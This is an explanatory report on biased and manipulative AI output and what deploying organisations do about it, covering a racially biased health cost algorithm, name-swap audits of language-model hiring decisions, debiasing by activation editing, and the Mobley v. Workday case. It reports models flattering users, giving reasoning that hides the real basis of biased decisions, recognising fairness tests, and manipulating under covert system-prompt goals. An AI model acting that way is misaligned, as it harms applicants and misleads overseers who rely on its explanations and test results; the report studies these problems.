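# Biased and manipulative output from AI systems, and what deploying organisations do about it

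## What biased and manipulative output are, and how they arise

Organisations use AI systems to sort job applications, pick benefit claims for investigation, choose which patients get extra nursing, and answer customers' questions. Some of these systems produce scores or rankings, and others produce text, images or speech. Any of them can produce biased output, which treats groups of people unfairly. Systems that talk to people or make pictures of them can also produce manipulative output, which misleads people. Research on the two problems is largely separate, but they enter a system at much the same points, and organisations that deploy AI have to deal with both.

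### Developers and deployers

A developer is an organisation that builds or trains an AI system, and a deployer is one that uses the system in its own work or offers it to the public. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model is both, while a hospital that buys risk-scoring software is only a deployer.

The developer chooses the training data, what the system learns to predict and, for a language model, the further training that shapes its answers. The deployer chooses whether to buy the system, which decisions should depend on its output, what cut-off to use, what standing instructions to give a chatbot, and whether anyone reviews the results. Commercial systems are usually proprietary, so a deployer may know little about how its own tool works, but it has records of what happened to the people concerned, which the developer may not have. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing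 Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) argues that the leaders who decide which tools a health system buys, deploys and monitors have the most direct leverage over whether those tools narrow or widen disparities.

### What counts as bias

Bias is a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how a system treats or describes groups of people or points of view. An isolated mistake is not bias, however serious it is. Some differences between groups are justified. For example, a program that finds patients for a diabetes clinic should select more people from a group with a higher rate of diabetes. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* gives a narrower definition for medicine: systematic disparities in performance between patient groups that lead to unfair or harmful outcomes. That definition suits a diagnostic model, but it would leave out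 a chatbot that describes one political party more warmly than another, because there may be no correct answer to measure the chatbot's performance against.

People who call a system biased may mean one of two things. One is that it treats similar cases differently. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe a test for this in a 2020 essay, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The tester writes two patient profiles that differ only in the name, one common among Americans of Chinese descent and the other among African Americans, and compares the system's treatment recommendations. This kind of test is called a paired audit. Most of what goes with ethnicity is harder to change than a name, so, as Kusner and Loftus point out, such experiments can underestimate discrimination.

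The other complaint is about unequal results, which can occur even when the system treats identical records the same way. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), a brief from a US health policy organisation, describes an appointment-scheduling algorithm that relied on patients' employment, postcode, type of insurance and past missed appointments. All of these correlate with race, and Black patients waited 33% longer than others. A paired audit that changed only the patient's name would probably have found nothing wrong. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

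Withholding race or sex from a system often fails to remove bias, because other inputs carry the same information, and sometimes it makes the bias worse. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares two versions of a health-risk score, one that uses race and one that doesn't. The race-blind version underpredicted the risks of Black participants, who made up 66.1% of the people in the top half of its ranking, against 74.4% when the score used race. This was partly because family history of disease went unreported at different rates in different racial groups.

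Suppose a city uses a model to flag benefit claims for investigation and wants to measure whether its results are unequal across groups. The model scores 1,000 claims from one group, 100 of which contain an error. It flags 150 claims, and 60 of those contain an error.

- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Here the favourable decision is to leave the claimant alone, and the rate is 850 out of 1,000, or 85%.
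- The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait sought whom the system flags anyway. That is 90 of the 900 correct claims, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged people whom the system flagged rightly, which is 60 of 150, or 40%.

Precision is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. In this example the false positive rate is 10%, but most of the people under investigation made no error. An auditor calculates each measure for each group and compares the results. For hiring in the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule is a rule of thumb that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. If women have the highest rate, with 25% receiving offers, then at least 20% of men should receive them. Two groups can match on one measure and differ on another, and a designer often cannot equalise all the measures at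 once.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, including with facts and reasons. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. Deception is manipulation that works by causing a false belief. These definitions follow a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The study distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. It also distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are laid out.

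A furniture shop's chatbot could use rational persuasion, manipulation or deception to sell a sofa. It uses rational persuasion if it truthfully tells a customer that the sofa has a ten-year guarantee. It manipulates her if it plays on her worry that she will regret hesitating and rushes her so that she doesn't compare prices, even if everything it says is true. It deceives her if it says only one sofa is left when the warehouse holds forty.

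These definitions are difficult to apply to software. Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing someone's capacity to reason, and it is not clear what it would mean for a language model to do anything deliberately. They do not need to settle this in practice, because they count manipulative cues in what the model writes and measure whether people's beliefs and behaviour change afterwards. A deployer can do the same, since it can inspect how a message works on its reader but not the motive behind it.

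Those two measurements correspond to two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done to a person by the attempt to manipulate her, because it does not respect her ability to deliberate. On this view, it occurs whether or not the attempt succeeds. Outcome harm occurs only if she changes her mind or conduct in a way that is against her interests. The customer who hears the lie about the last sofa but leaves without buying it has suffered only process harm.

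Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act forbids subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues think this is too narrow for testing a model before release. At that stage, testers can reliably observe what the model writes, but its eventual consequences have not happened yet, and it would be unethical to inflict serious harm on volunteers to measure them. They also say that small harms to many individuals may add up to a large harm to society. A deployer that looks only for serious harm may therefore miss a good deal of manipulation, though not all of it would necessarily be unlawful.

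### Where the problems enter

Bias and manipulation can enter a system through its training data, the target it learns to predict, post-training on human approval, the system prompt, the product's commercial goal, and the user's request.

**Training data.** A model reproduces the patterns in its data, including the gaps and errors. KFF notes that diagnostic models may do worse on darker skin because the training sets contain more data from lighter-skinned patients. Measuring instruments can also introduce errors. Pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood, vary in accuracy with skin characteristics, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives them as an example of measurement error that passes into the records on which developers train models. Collecting more data from the neglected group does not always solve the problem. KFF describes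 models trained only on Black people's social media posts that still predicted the severity of depression poorly in that group, whereas models trained on white people's posts worked well for white people. Language models learn from text that includes old medical errors about race, and KFF reports that several chatbots have repeated them. The text also includes a lot of sales talk and flattery, which a model can reproduce too.

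A system's target is the quantity it learns to predict or maximise. What an organisation cares about, such as whether someone is a good employee or a street is dangerous, is rarely recorded, so the developer picks a stand-in. Hiring models may predict supervisors' ratings, which reflect the supervisors' prejudices. Policing models predict recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police were looking. In a consumer product, the stand-in may be clicks or minutes of use, which a manipulative message can increase as readily as a helpful one.

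**Post-training on human approval.** Post-training follows a language model's first training on text and shapes how it answers. In one common method, people compare answers or give them a thumbs-up, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they preferred. Approval is another stand-in, in this case for quality. People may prefer a confident answer to an accurate one, and agreement to correction. The result can be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Raters' political views and social backgrounds can also bias how the model describes groups and causes.

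The **system prompt** is the set of standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives a model before the user writes anything. Changing it requires no retraining and takes effect at once. Akbulut and colleagues used system prompts to create their experimental conditions. One prompt contained a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues, while another contained a covert goal and an instruction not to deceive. Even an ordinary instruction such as "Keep the customer from cancelling" is a covert goal if the customer does not know about it. A system prompt can also introduce bias, for instance through an instruction to prefer applicants who would fit in with the present team.

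**The commercial goal.** The prompt, and often the target as well, reflects how the product is supposed to make money. A company that earns its money from long conversations has a reason to make them hard to leave. An insurer or hospital that wants to reduce spending has a reason to view patients in terms of what they cost. Earning money from long conversations and reducing spending are not improper goals in themselves.

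Some output is biased or deceptive because a user asked for it. A recruiter may ask a chatbot to shortlist only recent graduates, or someone may ask an image generator for a deepfake, which is a generated or altered image, recording or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Although the request comes from the user, the deployer decides what its product permits.

Even a system that passes all these points can do harm in use, for example when a hospital uses a reasonable score for the wrong decision. A systematic review of 30 studies, summarised by KFF, lists four interrelated causes of racial disparities from health-care AI: biased datasets, historical inequities encoded in the data, the design of the algorithm, and biased application or deployment.

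### A badly chosen target: cost as a stand-in for medical need

A case from US health care clearly shows how a target can go wrong. Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool of this kind. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

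The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the large academic hospital that supplied the data, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the software prompted their own doctor to consider enrolling them.

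Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their actual health, using records from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill there. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

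The software did its stated job of predicting costs well. A score is well calibrated across groups if people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. This score was very nearly calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that probably include difficulty in getting to care, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' own behaviour. The score therefore consistently underestimated Black patients' needs relative to those of white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* concludes that the model would have passed a conventional validity check.

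Human review did little to correct the bias. Among patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which is not a detectable difference (Obermeyer and colleagues report a p-value of 0.83). If the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score, the figure would have been 26.9%.

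Changing what the model predicted worked far better. The researchers trained new models in the same way, again without race, but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. However, the patients ranked highest by the health-based model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost-based model, which might matter to a hospital that mainly wants to save money. After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million patients of its own. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

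The evidence came from a deployer's records, which seems to support Runquist's view that the leverage lies with deployers. But eight large insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The article in Science had not named the software, but Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* identified the developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Fox 5 New York's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported that New York's regulators wrote to the group that the results were unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not". They called on it to show that the program, Impact Pro, did not discriminate, or to stop using it.

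The figures describe a single program, and the hospital records behind most of them are more than a decade old. The law has since placed more responsibility on deployers. A federal rule of 2024 prohibits hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, the term includes even paper flowcharts. The rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile (2024), also imposes an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to mitigate the risk of discrimination from their use. The cost algorithm would have fallen under that duty because it used age and sex, although the harm it did was racial. A similar tool with none of the listed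 inputs would fall outside the duty, though the general prohibition might still apply.

How strictly the government will enforce the rule is uncertain. Organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025. According to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, a reorganisation and changed priorities had by then made the intentions of the health department (HHS) less clear. In June 2026, HHS announced that a court had struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, and that HHS would keep enforcing those on race. KFF nevertheless describes a general federal retreat from equity requirements for health-care AI. Technical work on bias has also continued. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) developed a metric for finding bias in a dataset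 itself, whereas most earlier methods adjusted the model.

### Why a deployer faces both problems together

Optum's software ranked Black patients too low, but nobody at the company need have wished them ill. Predicting cost was ordinary practice in the industry, and partly sensible, since the programmes existed in part to save money. Manipulation can arise in the same way. A team that tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that loses the fewest subscribers may end up with one that makes customers feel guilty about leaving, even if nobody proposed it. Some cases are deliberate. The person who orders a deepfake knows what it is for, and some companies set out to mislead. But a deployer that looks only for bad intentions will overlook much of what its systems do.

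In both examples, an organisation optimised something easy to measure in place of something that mattered more. Insurance claims record costs, and an app records minutes of use and cancellations, but medical need and a user's real interests are harder to measure. The target may also be harder to fix when the problem is manipulation. The health researchers could offer hospitals a different target that still predicted costs reasonably well, but for a subscription business, the measure that manipulation improves may be revenue itself.

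Finally, a single output seldom reveals bias or manipulation. A deepfake or a crude slur may be obvious, but a risk score for one patient looks like any other, and one affectionate message from a chatbot may be harmless. Researchers found the disparity in the health software only when they compared thousands of scores with thousands of medical records. A rejected job applicant is even less able to detect bias, because she has one letter and nothing to compare it with. Somebody would have to submit the same application under another name to learn whether hers made a difference.

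## Experiments that change only the name on a résumé

In a paired audit, researchers send an employer the same résumé under two different names. Because the qualifications are identical, a difference in responses that persists over many pairs must come from the name. Economists ran these audits on human employers for years before anyone could run them on a language model.

### From employers to language models

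For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Some had names common among white Americans ("White-coded" names) and others had names common among Black Americans ("Black-coded" names). Résumés with White-coded names received 50% more callbacks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts that gap at about 3.2 percentage points, compared with a callback rate of 6.5% for résumés with Black-coded names.

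Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies. A Black-coded name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Men and women did about equally well on average, but the gender gap varied even more between companies because some favoured men and others favoured women.

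A language model is much easier to test than an employer. Researchers can submit the same résumé any number of times, get each response in seconds, and avoid wasting employers' time on fictitious applicants.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues copied the design of the large field experiment but used a model as the employer. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 entry-level US job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. A system prompt told the model that it was an HR hiring manager and should answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The model assessed each candidate separately.

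The oldest of the fourteen models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White-coded names. It gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it said yes only to the White-coded name, and in 443 only to the Black-coded one. The gap in callback rates is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points.

To check that this was not luck, the researchers used McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs with different answers. If the name made no difference, those 1,396 pairs should split about evenly, with some 698 on each side. The test statistic is

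(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396, or about 186.

The 1 is a small correction for counting in whole pairs. By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only one time in 20, so chance almost certainly doesn't explain a value of 186. The statistic measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the bias, which is 2.12 points. With four times as many pairs and the same bias, the statistic would be about four times as large.

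Whether 2.12 points is a large gap depends on the base rate. GPT-3.5-turbo recommended callbacks for 91% of candidates, so the callback rate for Black-coded names was about 98% of the rate for White-coded ones. That satisfies the 80% rule, which the employers in the 2004 study would have failed, at about 67%. But the model also rejected candidates with Black-coded names roughly a quarter more often than those with White-coded names, and a rejected applicant may care more about that comparison.

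The later models gave a different picture. The table shows which group each model favoured, and by how many percentage points.

| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | Women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
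| Llama-3.3-70B | No significant gap | Women, 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black, 0.37* | No significant gap |
| GPT-oss-120b | No significant gap | Women, 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black, 0.40* | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18* |
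| GLM-5.1 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |

*Not significant after allowing for the number of models tested.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. But the older generation is a single model, and many of the newer models are the small, cheap versions in their families. Some figures for GPT-oss-120b are also odd. Its answer was yes for 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt.

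GPT-oss-120b showed no gap, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, almost 12% of the total. These split nearly evenly, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would miss them.

Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the reversal, but they did not test this. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten open models before and after post-training, and varied the graduation date as well as the name. Post-training made the models better at choosing candidates whose skills and past jobs fitted the vacancy. It also made them 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. Gao and colleagues could not have found this, because both candidates in each of their pairs were the same age.

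Post-training also made the models agree with one another more. The share of candidates that every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and reached 21.7% for the worst-affected group. When employers' prejudices differ, as they did in the field experiment, an applicant rejected by one company may do better at the next. She loses that chance if all the companies use models that make the same choices.

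### A null result and its limits

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested newer models and found no reliable difference between groups. In an earlier study, models had favoured minority applicants when rating charitable aid requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. To see whether this also happened in hiring, lending and medical triage, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four.

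The plan compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women with men, for each way of asking and each field, making 36 comparisons. At the usual threshold of one in 20, about two of these would look significant by chance. After the researchers applied a standard correction for this, none was significant. The hiring ratings were among the closest to significance, with Black-coded names scoring 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale. In the accept-or-reject test for hiring, the gap was 0.2 points, and the margin of error ruled out a gap much above half a point.

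An experiment can also find nothing because it is too insensitive. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of known size to their triage rankings and tested whether their analysis recovered them. It measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For gaps of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, but the margins of error included zero. The ranking penalty in the charity study was only 0.067 of a place, so this test doesn't show that the analysis would have detected one that small.

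A larger sample of hiring rankings limited any penalty for Black-coded names to 0.052 of a place, below the charity study's figure of 0.067. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking effects the experiment could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 of a place, so it could have missed a penalty of 0.067. The null result therefore rules out a ranking penalty of the published size in hiring, and the researchers also rule out a rating advantage of the published size in all three fields. It does not rule out smaller effects, or bias that depends on something other than a name.

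This is hard to reconcile with Gao's results, because seven of the nine gaps that Gao and colleagues found in favour of Black-coded names were larger than half a point. One model, Qwen3.5-397B, was in both studies. The choice of résumés may explain part of the difference. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 base résumés for hiring, and a name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the candidate is borderline. Gao's thousands of postings probably produced more borderline cases.

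Another possible explanation is that models behave better when they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. When the four applications differed only in names that signalled race, the models picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list every time, and gave a similar answer 89% of the time without a list. They also gave all four candidates the same rank. But they responded in exactly the same way when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. They may have recognised four copies of one application, which no real recruiter would receive.

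The researchers also disguised the test by varying the candidates' qualifications along with their names. With the list, the models still called 70% of these requests fairness tests, but they also gave that label to 74% of similar requests in which race did not vary. The list evidently suggested the answer, since without it the figure for the disguised tests fell to 2%. For single applications, the format Gao used, it was zero. So recognition is a serious problem for side-by-side tests with identical résumés, but probably a small one for tests that show one candidate at a time.

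The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. In the disguised rankings, the first candidate listed gained 0.11 of a place, about twice the largest effect for any group, although the difference was within the margin of error. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found much larger order effects in four open models, and in the opposite direction. When comparing two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second. When it came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the weaker résumé more often than the stronger one. An employer can deal with this by running each comparison in both orders, or by scoring candidates separately.

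### Richer cues, salaries and summaries

Real résumés can reveal gender and ethnicity through more than a name. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. As well as names, they added titles, pronouns, memberships and adjectives that people tend to apply to men or women, such as "decisive" and "empathetic". Five mostly older models then estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was higher for male versions than for female versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

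Some of that gap came from the adjectives and job descriptions. In a smaller experiment with 300 résumés and four of the models, the researchers varied the wording and the name line separately. For the ordinary recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models and made no detectable difference in GPT-4o-mini. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all four. It is debatable whether the wording effect is bias, because an employer may learn something about the job a person did from a phrase like "technical lead".

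These models offered men more money, while most of the models in Gao's table favoured women for interviews, but the two findings are compatible. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested both hiring and pay on the same models from 2023 and 2024. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, yet most of the models offered women less money. An employer that audited only its shortlists would have concluded that the model favoured women.

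Many employers use a model to summarise applications and leave the choice of candidate to someone else. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated almost a million four-sentence summaries with different names attached. The first three sentences reported the candidate's experience and hardly changed with the name. The fourth assessed the candidate's fit for the job and occasionally changed a lot. For one chief executive applicant, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, which presents the skill as a capacity, and of "staff management" under a Black man's name, which presents it as an accomplishment.

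Nghiem and colleagues then had other models score the candidates. When the models saw only the fourth sentence, swapping one name for another changed about 9% or 10% of pass-or-fail decisions at a cut-off of 6 out of 10, depending on the scoring model. When they saw the whole summary, it changed 4.4%. No group consistently gained or lost from the fourth sentence, so comparing group averages would not have revealed a problem.

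Much of this variation had little to do with names. Of the summaries whose assessment changed sharply with the name, 72% to 88% also changed sharply when the researchers ran the same name again. A simple check would be to run each application twice and have a person review any with inconsistent results.

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two of the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, score 572 résumés and drew up shortlists of five for each of 11 jobs. Neither model's scores or rankings changed significantly with stated or implied gender, ethnicity or origin. But when the researchers ran the unchanged résumés seven times, an average run left out about 30% of GPT-6 Luna's usual shortlist and 18% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. That much variation between runs would make a small bias difficult to detect.

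Laya, a small model that outputs a decision without writing any text, gave identical answers every time but was barely better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. Adding a single line about the candidate removed between 12% and 24% of the shortlisted people from the shortlist, whatever the group.

### Instructions to be fair, and edits inside the model

The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In simple tests, where the prompt contained little more than a résumé and a question, the instructions worked, leaving gaps of under 2 percentage points in four open models.

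The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. In every case the models favoured Black over white candidates, and they generally favoured women over men. The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause.

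Asking models for reasons reduced the gaps only in some cases. The gaps in the three commercial models disappeared when the models had to give reasons before answering, but returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither a request for reasons nor a statement about diversity and fairness reliably reduced gender gaps in their older models. The request for reasons did make those models 15% to 40% less willing to hire anyone.

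The explanations were no use for detecting bias either. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender, and it gave sensible-sounding grounds for every decision.

Models can also show bias when résumés have no names. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni group to anonymous résumés, the open models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory.

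The method that worked best was to change how the model represents the candidate. As a language model reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks edited these in four steps:

1. They ran the model on texts about two groups, such as men and women, and averaged the activations for each.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result. This gives a direction, *u*, along which the model's activations differ between the groups.
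3. They found the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation, *v*, to the midpoint.

The last step replaces *v* with *v* − (*v·u* − *b*)*u*. Suppose men average 3 along the direction *u* and women average 1, so the midpoint *b* is 2. Activations at 2.8 and 1.1 both move to 2 and are otherwise unchanged. The model can then no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

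With this edit, gaps in the four open models usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, even with the company details under which the written instructions had failed. The edit also reduced the effect of the college clues, although the researchers had derived the directions from a separate set of simple made-up scenarios. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

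An employer can do this only with a model whose internal workings it can access. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet has to rely on instructions or ask the developer to make the edit. The edit removes only the differences it targets. Karvonen and Marks worked with two races and two genders, so their results give no evidence that it would reduce bias against older applicants.

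### What a deployer can infer from a published audit

A published audit is good evidence about the model, prompt and question it tested, and much weaker evidence about anything else. In Gao's table, the earliest of three OpenAI models favours White-coded names, the next favours Black-coded names, and the latest shows no significant gap. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, adding a paragraph about the company was enough to create a large gap. An employer should therefore not assume that its own system is fair, or that it discriminates against a particular group, because a study reached that conclusion about the model. None of these experiments ran inside an employer's working system, such as the Workday screening software that is the subject of a class action in California.

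Published audits are mainly useful as a guide to what to test. Ul Haq and colleagues recommend that employers run audits on their own applicants' data and repeat them after every model update. The employer should use the prompt, job descriptions and answer format that it uses in practice, and vary graduation dates as well as names. It should also run unchanged résumés several times, because it can't interpret the effect of a new name without knowing how often the answer changes when the résumé stays the same.

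The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the gap. An employer whose system behaved like GPT-3.5-turbo in Gao's test would need about 1,000 pairs for a four-in-five chance of detecting the bias. For a gap like that of Claude Haiku 4.5, it would need about 6,600. A small employer that tests 50 résumés and finds no difference has learned very little. In some settings, choosing the test cases carefully can reduce the number needed. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias of a hate-speech detector to a set accuracy with 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling, but its method requires the correct answers to be labelled in advance.

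Even a large and careful paired audit will miss unequal results that don't depend on the name, such as those caused by marking down career breaks. To find them, an employer has to compare who applied with who passed the screening.

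## Hiring software in court and under mandatory audit

Employers and their software suppliers hold the records that would show whether hiring software produces unequal results, and they seldom publish them. In the United States, rejected applicants can try to obtain these records by suing. The most prominent test of this approach is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California. A government can also order employers to publish figures drawn from the records, which New York City has tried since 2023 through Local Law 144.

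### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

The Supreme Court accepted the idea of disparate impact in 1971, in a case about a power company that demanded high-school diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them. Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991. An applicant who sues on this basis doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Under Title VII, the argument has three steps:

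1. The applicant identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a significant disadvantage to a protected group.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. If the employer proves that, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less harmful practice that would have served the employer's purpose and that the employer refused to adopt.

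Suppose a program rejects everyone with a career break of more than a year, and so rejects more women than men. The employer would need evidence that people with such breaks do the job worse. If it had that evidence, rejected women could still argue that a short skills test would have predicted performance equally well while excluding fewer women.

Age claims are weaker. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, but an employer can win by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a fairer method was available. This matters for the Workday case because the largest group of people who have joined it allege age discrimination.

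### A software vendor as the employers' agent

Workday sells software that companies use to collect, process and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not explain how a software company could be liable or which practice had caused the harm. He filed a fuller complaint a month later.

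Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarised Mobley's new allegations in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley said that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday and been rejected every time. One job, at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, had requirements that matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. His résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, which is historically Black, so software could have inferred both his race and his approximate age. He also alleged that personality tests on the platform disadvantaged people with depression.

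Lin had to assume that these allegations were true and decide only whether they could support a case. She therefore did not find that Workday's software discriminates, and no judge has found so since.

The main legal question was whether Mobley could sue Workday under federal discrimination law. That law applies to employers, and Workday argued that it was only a supplier. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers give it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. It makes no difference whether the agent does that job with staff or software.

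She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. An employer could use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over 40, but the spreadsheet's maker would have no part in that decision. Workday's tools, if they worked as Mobley alleged, recommended some candidates and rejected others.

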